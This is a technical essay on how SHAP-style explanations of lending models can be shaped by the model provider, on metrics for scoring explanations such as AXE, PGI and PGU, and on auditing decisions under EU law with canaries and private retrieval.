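When marginal SHAP keeps military service, half its filled-in inputs are real, so $Q=0.5$. With $B=1$, the bound is 1. The outputs in this example lie between 0 and 1, so they can differ by at most 1 rather than 2, which lowers the bound to 0.5. The gap between the two models equals this bound, since $v(\{2\})$ is 0.5 for $f$ and 1 for $g$.

The features do not have to be perfect copies, either. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider a family of linear models

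$$f_\alpha(x)=(1+\alpha)x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2+x_3$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same underlying quantity, each with a little independent noise. With $\alpha=0$ the model uses both features equally, and with $\alpha=1$ it ignores $x_2$. These two models' predictions differ by $x_1-x_2$, which is typically about 0.014 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The predictions themselves vary by 2 or more. For a person with $x_1$ and $x_2$ both close to 1, marginal SHAP gives these features credits of about 1 and 1 under the first model and about 2 and 0 under the second. These are ordinary regression formulas, and nobody designed either of them to conceal anything.

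### What conditional SHAP gives up

Conditional SHAP seems like the obvious remedy because it only uses inputs that could occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) recommends it for this reason, giving an example from census data in which marginal SHAP can create a husband who has never married.

It does close the gap. Lin and colleagues prove that two models that agree on all real inputs get the same credits under conditional SHAP, and they suggest a stronger form of implementation invariance to describe this, one that applies even if the models disagree on off-data inputs. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a version for models that agree approximately:

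$$\lVert \phi(f_1)-\phi(f_2)\rVert\le\lVert f_1-f_2\rVert$$

Both sides are root-mean-square differences over the real population. A bank that changes its model without changing any decisions therefore cannot change the explanations, provided the conditional averages are correct.

The drawback is that conditional SHAP cannot show which feature a model uses. In the example, it gives military service a credit of 0.25 even though $f$ does not use it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) notes that this violates the dummy axiom, and describes a linear model for predicting diabetes that did not use 7 of its 10 variables. A version of SHAP with a fixed baseline gave those 7 no credit.

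*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* uses the same two-feature population to defend marginal SHAP. It distinguishes a person's actual features from the values entered into the program. No woman in this country has served, but anyone can enter 0 for sex and 1 for service, and the program will return an answer. The inputs cause the output, however sex and service are related in the outside world. The way to find out what the output depends on is therefore to set some inputs by hand and leave the others as they usually are, which is what marginal SHAP does.

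In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that both versions have their uses. They trained a linear model to predict whether people in a US health survey would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, which is closely related to waist circumference. When they included body mass index among the features to be explained, conditional SHAP gave it credit and gave the other features less. They see this as useful because conditional SHAP can reveal when a model still depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers removed.

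They then tried both versions on two practical tasks. The first used a model trained to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by the credit each version gave them, set the top features one after another to their average values, and measured how much the predicted risk fell. Marginal SHAP did far better, but this was close to inevitable. In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the marginal credit is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the output changes when $x_i$ moves to its average. The test also changes one feature while leaving related ones alone, so it can itself produce off-data inputs.

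For the second task, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than marginal SHAP did, because the trained model tended to use only one gene from each group of related genes. A biologist doesn't much care which gene in a group the model used, but an examiner investigating a bank does need to know which inputs its model uses. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal SHAP for explaining loan refusals, and Miroshnikov and colleagues, who work for a US lender, recommend it whenever the model itself needs explaining. This is awkward for the examiner, because marginal SHAP is the version that a bank can influence without changing any decisions.

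This trade-off would remain even with a better explainer. An explainer that gives the same explanation to all models that agree on real inputs must give $f$ and $g$ the same explanation. It therefore can't also name the feature each model uses, because $f$ and $g$ use different features.

Which model the bank runs can matter even if both approve the same people today. Once the country lets women serve, $f$ will refuse the first woman veteran who applies, while $g$ will approve her. This is a reason not to ignore off-data behaviour altogether, because an input that never occurs today may occur next year. The difference may also matter in law, since a US lender has to describe the factors it actually considered.

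Conditional SHAP also has practical problems. Its conditional averages require a model of how all the features are related, which is hard to estimate when there are many features, and in an adversarial context someone has to decide who estimates it. Its credits can also be less stable between similar applicants. Lin and colleagues show that if $v(S)$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of input under marginal SHAP, the corresponding limit under conditional SHAP is $L+2BM$, where $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features shifts as the kept ones change. $M$ can be large when features are close copies of each other, which is also when marginal SHAP is easiest to influence.

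### Scoring explanations on real applicants

Whichever explainer the bank uses, decision-level evaluation needs a score for its explanations of this particular model. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose one, called AXE, in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. They start with three principles for any such score. "Local contextualization" means that explanations should depend on the person, so a good metric does not reward an explainer for giving everyone the same explanation. The other two principles are requirements discussed earlier. "Model relativism" means that explanations should depend on the model, and "on-manifold evaluation" means that they should not depend on its off-data outputs.

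They argue that existing metrics each violate at least one of these. Some metrics compare an explanation with an answer key. For a linear model $0.7x_1+0.3x_2$, the key is usually the pair of weights, and the metrics check, for example, whether the explanation ranks the features in the right order with the right signs. An explanation then gets full marks if it gives both features positive credit and gives $x_1$ more than $x_2$. It would get the same marks if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, although $x_2$ hardly matters in the first model and matters almost as much as $x_1$ in the second. This is a fair complaint about metrics that check only ranks and signs, but comparing the sizes of the credits as well would partly address it.

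Other metrics change some features and see whether the output moves. Let $T$ be the $n$ features to which an explanation gives the most credit, $U$ the $n$ features to which it gives the least, and $x'$ a copy of $x$ with random changes to the features named in the subscript. Then

$$\text{PGI}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim T}\,|f(x)-f(x')|,\qquad \text{PGU}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim U}\,|f(x)-f(x')|$$

PGI, the "prediction gap on important feature perturbation", should be high, and PGU, the same measure for unimportant features, should be low. Both rely on altered inputs, many of which may be outside the data distribution.

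AXE uses no altered inputs. For each applicant, it takes the $n$ features with the largest credits, ignoring their signs, and finds the $k$ people in the data who are most similar to her on those features alone. It then predicts her decision from the decisions that the model gave these neighbours. If $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for applicant $i$ and $N$ is the number of applicants, the score is the share of correct predictions:

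$$\text{AXE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i=f(x_i)\big]$$

AXE is based on the idea that if the applicant's income decided her refusal, the model should also have refused most people with a similar income. The procedure has to exclude the applicant from her own neighbours, although the published algorithm does not state this. Otherwise, with $k=1$ and a feature on which no two people have the same value, she would be her own nearest neighbour and every explanation would score 1. Because AXE ignores signs, it also cannot detect an explanation that names the right feature but reverses its effect.

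Rawal and colleagues illustrate AXE with four clusters of points, centred on $(2,2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,-2)$, and a model that returns 1 whenever $x_1>0$. If an explanation for the point $(2,2)$ names $x_1$, the point's neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where the model returns 1 for every point, so they predict its output correctly. If the explanation names $x_2$, the neighbours come from the two clusters at the top, where the model returns 1 for half the points and 0 for the other half, so they predict its output no better than chance. AXE scores the two explanations at about 1.0 and 0.5.

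PGI has trouble with the same point. Small changes to $x_1$ never move it past zero, where the output changes, so both explanations get a PGI score of 0. Larger changes give the explanations different scores, but they also put more of the altered points outside the clusters. A tester would have to choose the right size of change, and Rawal and colleagues argue that she could do this only if she already knew which explanation to expect.

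Rawal and colleagues also ran a wider comparison on four data sets, with two kinds of model and seven explainers. One explainer assigned its credits at random, so any useful metric should rank it last. They report that none of the eight earlier metrics did so reliably, and that PGI and PGU ranked it particularly well. The AXE scores changed little with the number of neighbours.

### The test on ten misleading models

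Rawal and colleagues used models that other researchers had designed to mislead LIME or SHAP. These models decide by a single protected feature, which is sex in a set of German credit records and race in two criminal justice data sets, COMPAS and Communities and Crime. LIME and SHAP instead attribute the decisions to one or two harmless features, which Rawal and colleagues call foils. The combinations of data set, explainer and number of foils gave ten cases.

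In each case they scored explanations that named the protected feature, explanations that named a foil, and explanations that named some other feature. A metric passed if it scored the correct explanation above every foil. These are the results for a COMPAS model designed to mislead SHAP with one foil, with the sign of PGU reversed so that higher is always better:

| Metric | Protected feature (correct) | Foil | Other features |
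| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGI | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| PGU, sign reversed | −0.091 | −0.077 | −0.090 |
| AXE | 0.968 | 0.761 | 0.527 |

AXE passed in all ten cases. PGI failed in three and PGU in seven, although two of PGU's failures were partial because the correct explanation beat one of the two foils. The pass mark was lenient towards PGI, which passed two of the four COMPAS cases even though, in all four, it gave a higher average score to explanations naming other irrelevant features than to the correct one.

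This is good evidence against PGI and PGU, but much weaker evidence for AXE. If an explainer and the metric that checks it both rely on altered inputs, the model's off-data behaviour can mislead both. An examiner who used PGI to check SHAP on one of these models might well have approved a false explanation.

One reason is that AXE could hardly have failed. The models decide by a single feature, and a person's neighbours on that feature nearly all get the same decision, so the correct explanation scored between 0.955 and 1.000, close to the maximum of 1. A foil could at best have scored about as high, and only if it predicted the decisions almost as well as the protected feature. A model that weighs ten features against each other would be a harder test, because the correct explanation might not have this advantage.

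The ten cases also amount to roughly three independent tests of AXE, one for each data set. AXE uses only the data, the model's decisions on real people and the explanation. All the models for one data set decide by the same protected feature, so they make nearly the same decisions and AXE gives nearly the same scores. In the four COMPAS cases, the correct explanation scored between 0.956 and 0.992, and the foils between 0.731 and 0.761.

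Rawal and colleagues also wrote the candidate explanations by hand, each with one important feature. This makes the comparison clear, but LIME and SHAP produce explanations that spread credit over many features, and the experiment does not show how well AXE separates a slightly wrong explanation from a correct one. Finally, the models were built to fool LIME and SHAP. They differ from an openly biased model mainly in their outputs on inputs outside the data distribution, which AXE never uses, so the experiment did not really test AXE under attack.

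*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, which reports the same ten cases, goes further and claims that AXE "can determine when protected attributes are used to make predictions". The military service example shows that this is not true in general. Suppose the bank deploys $f$. A male applicant's neighbours are men if the explanation names sex, and people who have served if it names military service. In both cases, $f$ approved them all. A woman's neighbours are women under either explanation, and $f$ refused them all. Both explanations therefore get a perfect score of 1.0, and they would get the same score if the bank had deployed $g$.

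The two explanations tie exactly only if the two features agree on every point. In the four-cluster illustration, AXE scored the explanations differently because two of the clusters contained points where the features disagreed. Without those clusters, both explanations would score 1.0 there too.

In this example, PGI correctly ranks the explanation that names sex higher, because changing an applicant's sex changes the output of $f$ and changing his military service does not. But this ranking depends on the output of $f$ for a woman who has served, and a bank can choose what its model returns for her. Choosing a metric therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing between the two versions of SHAP.

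It also creates a tension between two of the principles, model relativism and on-manifold evaluation. In the 2025 paper, model relativism requires only that a metric not always favour the same explanation when the model changes. The 2026 paper strengthens this to say that if two models make similar predictions by different internal mechanisms, the metric should encourage different explanations. $f$ and $g$ would then need different explanations, but on-manifold evaluation requires the same one because they differ only on off-data inputs. AXE satisfies on-manifold evaluation, so it cannot satisfy the stronger form of model relativism.

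### A provider who knows the metric

If regulators adopted a metric, banks would learn how it works. Rawal and colleagues provide a useful way to think about this, although they apply it only to other people's metrics. Many metrics measure how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs on altered copies of $x$. For any such metric, one can define an explainer that gives each $x$ the credits with the best score, so it comes top by definition. If the metric uses squared errors and normally distributed changes to $x$, this explainer is LIME. As the changes shrink towards zero it becomes the gradient, and another way of altering the inputs gives SHAP. A metric of this kind therefore mostly gives high scores to explainers that share its assumptions.

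The same reasoning applies to AXE. For each applicant, its ideal explainer selects the features for which applicants with similar values got the same decision. This explainer would get the best possible AXE score without anyone examining how the model works, and where several features score equally well, the bank could choose the one that looks best.

Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties matter too. Suppose the model approves men, half the applicants are men, and military service matches sex for a share $\rho$ of both men and women, with $\rho$ above one half. With enough neighbours, the two explanations score

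$$\text{AXE}(\text{sex})=1,\qquad \text{AXE}(\text{service})=\rho$$

The false explanation falls short by only $1-\rho$. In the ten cases, the foils scored between 0.680 and 0.765, well below the correct explanations. But a feature that matched the protected one for 95 per cent of applicants would score 0.95, almost as high as the correct explanation in the weakest of those cases. Ordinary data often contain features this closely related, and the provider usually decides which features to collect.

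AXE still makes concealment harder. A bank cannot raise its AXE score by changing what its model returns for people who do not exist, which is the easiest way to influence LIME, marginal SHAP or PGI. It has to find a closely related feature or change decisions about real applicants. Changed decisions affect its business, and other people can observe them.

As of October 2026, nobody outside the group appears to have published a reply to AXE or repeated the test. The most informative experiment would use models that weigh several features, data in which a harmless feature is strongly correlated with a protected one, explanations from real explainers, and a team that tries to get false explanations past AXE.

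An examiner would also have less to compare than Rawal and colleagues did. They had the correct explanation as well as the false ones, while the bank supplies only its own. A score of 0.95 for "military service" would look excellent to an examiner who didn't know that "sex" scores 1.0. She can find that out if she has the applicants' data and the model's decisions, because she can write the rival explanations herself, as Rawal and colleagues did. But then she is measuring which features predict the decisions, which she could do without the bank's explanation.

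## The case for testing decisions and setting explanations aside

If an examiner can use AXE without the bank's explanation, she may not need that explanation at all. Bordt and colleagues had already argued in 2022, for different reasons, that an examiner in an adversarial context should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions. First, a provider has so much freedom in producing an explanation that nobody can hold it to a particular one. Second, an examiner with enough access to check explanations could use the same access to look for discrimination directly.

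### What the provider gets to choose

The provider chooses the model, the explainer, the explainer's settings, and the reference data that some explainers compare an applicant with. From ordinary choices that it could defend in court, it can pick the ones that give the most convenient explanations, without attacking the explainer.

Bordt and colleagues trained a gradient boosted tree, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on US census records from 1994. It predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 with 87 per cent accuracy. They ran four explainers on the same prediction for the same person. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to age, while an explainer based on DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, gave the most to capital gains. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things and so don't really disagree. They argue that this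 is the problem, because a bank that can choose its explainer can choose which of those things to report.

A regulator could remove that choice by prescribing one explainer, but the explainer would still have settings. LIME's output depends on how many altered copies it makes and how quickly their weight falls with distance from the original. Researchers have proposed sensible defaults for some of these settings. Counterfactuals look harder to standardise. The German Credit data describe each borrower by 20 features, and with a common black-box model there were more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. A friendly adviser could let the borrower pick whichever change suits her best, but a bank worried about complaints can send her the counterfactual that is least useful for a complaint, even though it is true.

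The choice of model can change an explanation even when the explainer and its settings stay the same. On records of diabetes patients, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether the disease would progress by more than the median amount within a year. The two models were 71 and 74 per cent accurate and agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions. SHAP still explained them differently for a patient on whom they agreed. Faithful explanations of different models should differ, so this doesn't show that SHAP failed. But an examiner could hardly object to either model, so the provider is free to choose the one whose explanations it prefers.

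Counterfactuals can change even more from one model to another. For a typical borrower in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a gradient boosted tree also worked for a logistic regression, although both models had made the same decision about her. This can hurt a borrower even if the bank is hiding nothing, because she may spend a year making the change its letter recommended and then find that the bank has replaced its model with one that still rejects her. On a set of breast cancer data, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed only one measurement, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none.

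Using the same cancer data, Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on the true diagnoses and another of the same type on random labels. The first was right 96 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. This is close to the data check that Adebayo and colleagues ran on saliency maps, but the evidence is thinner because readers must compare bar charts by eye, with no measure of similarity. The supplement does, however, show the first cases in the test set rather than a hand-picked selection. The result supports testing decisions because such a test easily separates the two classifiers. An examiner with thirty patients whose diagnoses she already knew would see one classifier get nearly all of them right and the other do worse than chance.

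The last choice is the reference data, which SHAP uses to fill in missing values. Bordt and colleagues made a small artificial data set with two groups of people and explained the decision about one person in the first group. When they changed the reference data from that group alone to the whole population, nearly all the credit moved from one feature to the other.

A linear model shows why. Let the score be 0.4 for being a man plus 0.01 for every £1,000 of income. Half the applicants are men, and the average income is £40,000 among women and among applicants as a whole. Under marginal SHAP, a feature's credit is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the reference average. For a woman who earns £30,000, the credits are:

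| Reference data | Credit for sex | Credit for income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Women only | 0 | −0.1 |

If a bank explains why it refused a woman by comparing her only with other women, it will never name her sex as a reason, however heavily its model weighs sex. The bank could even defend this as comparing similar applicants.

### Why the examiner cannot insist on the correct explanation

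These choices matter because, according to Bordt and colleagues, there is no single correct explanation of a decision for the examiner to demand. We expect a witness in court to tell the truth about what happened, but they think a complicated function has no unique "true internal reason" for its output that an expert could find. They compare this to clustering data, where two different groupings may both be reasonable and neither is more correct. Sanity checks can rule out a hopeless explainer, but they can't decide between two plausible ones.

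An explainer is also limited to the features in the data. If smoking causes a disease but the data contain only age and blood pressure, an explainer may attribute the model's prediction to age. That explanation could be correct about the model even though age didn't cause the patient's disease.

The argument for testing decisions works if a decision can have several true explanations and the provider will choose among them. The stronger claim, that no correct explanation exists, is easy to overstate. If a model ignores sex, then "sex decided it" is false, and the tests on models with known behaviour depend on some explanations being false in this way. Shanklin and colleagues also showed that some of the disagreement disappears once people say which question they are asking.

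For example, a bank might refuse everyone who earns less than £35,000 and everyone who lives in certain postcodes. An applicant who earns £30,000 and lives in one of those postcodes would be refused under either rule alone. The bank's letter will truthfully cite only her income. An examiner who checks only whether the letter is true will approve it without learning about the postcode rule.

### What European law requires

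Bordt and colleagues found no general duty to explain decisions in the draft of the EU's AI Act, and asked legislators to clarify whether explanations were an obligation in their own right or one way of being transparent. The final Act added a right to an explanation in Article 86. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for this right and argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that what people learn under it must let them challenge decisions effectively.

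The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current wording. A person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

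The AI Act's wording doesn't clearly settle when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed parts of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were running late. It kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms, and Article 86 has no separate date. However, under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the main rules on Annex III systems, including those that classify a system as high-risk, don't apply until 2 December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that until then it has no high-risk system and owes nobody an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could answer that a place on the Annex III list is enough.

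An older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in Case C-203/22, brought by a customer in Austria who could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that the company might meet this requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

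The words "actually applied" require a true explanation, which is more than many companies might have wanted. But the explanation the Court suggests is a counterfactual, and the German Credit experiment shows that a lender may have many true counterfactuals to choose from. The law could also change again. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the wider reform package would also amend the GDPR, and that those amendments were still being negotiated.

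Neither right makes the provider want to give a useful answer. Bordt and colleagues observe that we come to trust a human expert through repeated dealings, in which she eventually loses our trust if she gives a false explanation. But a refused applicant usually gets one letter and has no further dealings with the bank.

### Testing the decisions

An examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with a decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do this no longer needs the explanation. In the postcode example, she can submit two applications that both list an income of £50,000 and differ only in postcode. If the bank approves one and refuses the other, she has found the rule that the letter left out.

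She can also compare groups. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the approval rates of two groups. If $p_{1,S}$ and $p_{0,S}$ are the shares of men and women approved in a set $S$ of test applicants, the gap is

$$d_S=p_{1,S}-p_{0,S}$$

If the model approves 120 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, the gap in approval rates is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. The examiner compares this gap with the regulator's tolerance $\varepsilon$. A related measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among applicants who deserved approval, for instance because they later repaid their loans. This is often closer to what people mean by fair treatment, but it requires the examiner to know who would have repaid.

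The demographic parity gap doesn't depend on an explainer. It is 1 for both military service models, so the bank cannot reduce it by switching from one to the other.

Measuring a small gap in approval rates between two groups takes many queries. When about half of each group is approved, estimating the gap to within two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes nearly 5,000 queries per group. An examiner with a few hundred queries can find gross discrimination but will often miss a gap of two or three percentage points.

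Even with more access, an examiner can't rely on the provider's explanations, according to Bordt and colleagues. With the code and training data, she could confirm that the bank ran a standard explainer with reasonable settings, but she could not show that it had picked the wrong model or the wrong reference data. If a network's design works well on the bank's own data, she has little basis for calling it inappropriate. She would do better to retrain the model and run her own tests, although for a system built by a large team that may be more work than she can manage.

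Bordt and colleagues go too far in concluding that query access makes explanations "useless". An explanation can help the examiner decide where to look, and it commits the provider to a claim. If a bank writes that an applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, the examiner can check this with one query, and a false statement would be evidence against the bank. Bordt and colleagues also say that the examiner's tests may resemble some explainers, and that what matters is that she designs and runs them. Their argument therefore applies much less to explainers the examiner uses as tools than to explanations the provider supplies.

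### When the provider answers untruthfully

Decision tests also have a weakness, because the examiner's queries normally go through the provider's system, and the provider can give her different answers from those its customers get. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find fraudulent advertisements, and removed the advertisements those searches would show.

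An auditor can protect herself with canaries, which are test queries whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she got them through the provider's public service. If the provider gives a different answer to one of these during the audit, she has caught it. The chance of this depends on four quantities:

- $n$ is the number of queries in the audit set.
- $m$ is the number of those queries for which the provider falsifies the answer.
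- $k$ is the number of canaries the auditor has.
- $q$ is the probability that a canary in the audit set remains indistinguishable to the provider, so that it cannot selectively avoid falsifying that answer.

A canary exposes the provider if the provider fails to recognise it, which has probability $q$, and if its answer is one of the falsified ones, which has probability $m/n$. Each canary therefore succeeds with probability $qm/n$ and fails with probability $1-qm/n$. If the canaries are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-qm/n)^k$, and so

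$$P(\text{detection})=1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

For an audit of 1,000 queries, this gives:

| Falsified answers $m$ | Probability $q$ | Canaries $k$ | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 60 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 60 | 78% |
| 10 | 1 | 60 | 45% |
| 10 | 1 | 300 | 95% |

With sixty canaries, an auditor will usually catch a provider that falsifies one answer in twenty, but will more often than not miss one that falsifies one in a hundred. The formula also counts a single mismatch as proof, but a provider would probably say that it had updated its model since the auditor collected her answers, so she would need to collect them shortly before the audit.

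The least demanding remedy is to set up the audit so that a provider who wants to cheat must falsify more answers. Godinot and colleagues do this by hiding which queries the auditor will check. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large candidate set of people, and the provider records the model's decision on every one of them. The provider then sends the auditor a short cryptographic digest of the record, so it cannot change the record later without her noticing. She picks her audit set at random from the candidates and looks up only those answers using private information retrieval, which lets her fetch database entries without the database's owner learning which ones. The provider reveals no more decisions than in an ordinary audit, and each lookup takes about 0.12 seconds for a database of one gibibyte.

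Since the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to make the whole candidate set look fair. Godinot and colleagues estimated the effect on three data sets, for a provider that wanted to hide half of its model's demographic parity gap. For race in the COMPAS criminal justice data, with 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68 to 90 per cent. In a set of tweets that a model had classified as hateful or not, with language as the protected attribute, it rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent. The gap there was tiny and the smaller group made up 8 per cent of the candidates, so the provider could hide it with very few false answers.

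These percentages are calculated from the formula, not observed in audits of providers that tried to deceive. The improvement also depends heavily on how cautious the provider is. The theorem behind the protocol gives a number of falsified answers that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, but it doesn't prove that a smaller number would fail. In all seven settings, the calculation has the provider remove the entire gap from the candidate set, which is twice what it wanted to hide. The falsified share of answers therefore doubles almost by construction, and the chance of detection rises with it. A provider that accepted a larger risk of failing the audit would falsify fewer answers, so the protocol would catch it less often than the paper's table shows, although hiding the queries is still clearly better than announcing them.

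Godinot and colleagues describe two other defences. In one, the auditor has private knowledge of what the right answers should look like. The other uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. These proofs can give stronger guarantees, but they need the provider's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing. Encrypting the auditor's inputs would remove the need to agree on a candidate set, but running a large model on encrypted data is still slow. When an audit does use a candidate set, a pass may mean little for people who don't resemble anyone in it.

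A provider can also answer every query truthfully and deploy a different model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a limited audit leaves possible in this case. They assume that the new model must match the audited one on everyone the auditor checked and can do anything elsewhere. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap between the groups if the company reversed them, $B$ the number of people the auditor can check, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. However well the auditor picks those people, the company can still increase the gap by at least

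$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\;0\right\}$$

With 1,000 people in each group and half of each approved, the gap is 0 and $N$ is 1,000. An audit of 200 people still allows a gap of up to 0.8. The auditor would have to check 1,000 people, half of everyone in the data, to reduce the bound to zero.

That is a worst case, and a rather strange one, because it assumes a company that wants to discriminate as much as possible and doesn't care whether its borrowers will repay. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to logistic regressions or neural networks, the gaps it could open were smaller than the bound. Larger audits still reduced these gaps but didn't remove them, so one audit before release is not enough. Canaries also help if the auditor keeps collecting decisions about real customers after the audit, since a replacement model will sooner or later make a decision that contradicts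 an answer the provider gave her.

### What decision tests cannot show

Even when every answer is true, a test covers only the inputs submitted. If a hidden rule affects one applicant in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 random applicants has about a 90 per cent chance of missing them all. Targeted queries are much more likely to find the rule, but only if the examiner already suspects something. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million possible inputs, and the examiner may never think of a rule that depends on a combination of four or five features. The problem is far larger for language models, whose inputs can be almost any text. A later section covers how black-box tools perform in audits of these models.

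Decision tests also have trouble with laws that require reasons for decisions. In the military service example, an examiner cannot tell from decisions about real applicants whether the model uses sex or service, and the bank can choose the model's decision for an imaginary woman who has served. This matters to an examiner who has to decide whether a refusal letter names the factors the lender actually considered, though not to one who only wants to know whether women get loans.

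The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her. A finding that approval rates differ by 15 percentage points may help a regulator act against the bank, and may eventually help her too, but it doesn't tell her what to change or whether her own refusal was a mistake. Article 86 and the GDPR give rights to individuals, and a bank can't meet its obligations to them with a table of group averages. Bordt and colleagues would answer that a misleading letter doesn't help her either. That is true, but it does little for someone with a legal right to a good explanation.

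They leave open what query access can establish, and don't claim that it lets an examiner assess everything that matters in law. They also concede that no outside testing removes all of a provider's discretion over a black-box model. For anyone unwilling to leave the provider any discretion, they think the only solution is to forbid such models and require ones that are interpretable or otherwise constrained.

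## The case for limiting which models may be explained

Bordt and colleagues treat a ban on black-box models as a last resort. Bordt and von Luxburg later worked with Günther and colleagues on theorems that imply an examiner should first ask for a restriction on the model. If she knows nothing about what kind of model a bank uses, a true explanation of one decision from any of the common explainers gives her almost no information about how the model treats everyone else.

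Neither level of testing fixes this. A method-level test can show that an explainer's statements are true of every test model, and a decision-level test can show that they are true of the bank's model, but a true statement can still carry no information. The problem also arises without a dishonest bank, for example when a developer debugs her own model.

### When an explanation carries information

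The explanation "the model refused you because its output was 'refuse'" is perfectly faithful but useless, because the applicant already knew it. Günther and colleagues therefore compare what an examiner knows before and after reading an explanation.

She starts with a class $\mathcal F$ of models that the bank might be using, for instance all decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row. Learning the applicant's result $f(x_0)$ leaves her with the models that agree on it:

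$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

The explanation then leaves her with those that would also have produced the same explanation:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation can rule out some models without being useful. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps at a threshold, so its gradient is zero for nearly every applicant. Reporting a gradient of zero therefore rules out only the trees with a threshold exactly at this applicant's income. The remaining trees can still treat other people in all the ways that the original set could.

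To capture this, the definition uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random labels. Draw $n$ people at random and toss a coin for each, writing $\sigma_i=+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. Find the model in the class whose outputs match the tosses best, and average its score over all draws and tosses:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{x,\sigma}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

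If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A class with only one model has a complexity of 0, because on average the coins match its outputs as often as they don't. For two people, a class with two models, "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone", has a complexity of 0.5. Half the time the two coins land the same way and one of the models matches them perfectly, scoring 1. The rest of the time they land differently and both models score 0.

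An explanation is informative if it lowers this number:

$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$$

### A true slope that reveals nothing

A small example shows how an explanation can fail this test. Let $x$ be income in units of £100,000, and let a positive score mean approval. The bank's model is $f(x)=x-0.5$, which approves everyone who earns more than £50,000. An applicant who earns £30,000 scores −0.2, and the explainer correctly reports a slope of 1, so each extra £1,000 adds 0.01 to her score. She would probably conclude that another £20,000 or so would get her the loan.

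Now consider $g(x)=0.1-x$. This model also gives her −0.2, but it refuses everyone who earns more than £10,000. Its slope is −1, so the explanation seems to rule it out. However, a tiny change near £30,000 is enough to bring it back. Let $t=x-0.3$, and for $|t|<\varepsilon$ define

$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)+2t\left(1-\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^2$$

with $\tilde g=g$ everywhere else. The added term is 0 at $t=0$ and has a slope of 2 there. So $\tilde g$ gives the applicant a score of −0.2 with a slope of $-1+2=1$, exactly as $f$ does. If $\varepsilon=0.001$, then $\tilde g$ differs from $g$ only for incomes within £100 of hers, and by less than 0.001. It still refuses everyone above £10,000, and the explanation the applicant received is true of it.

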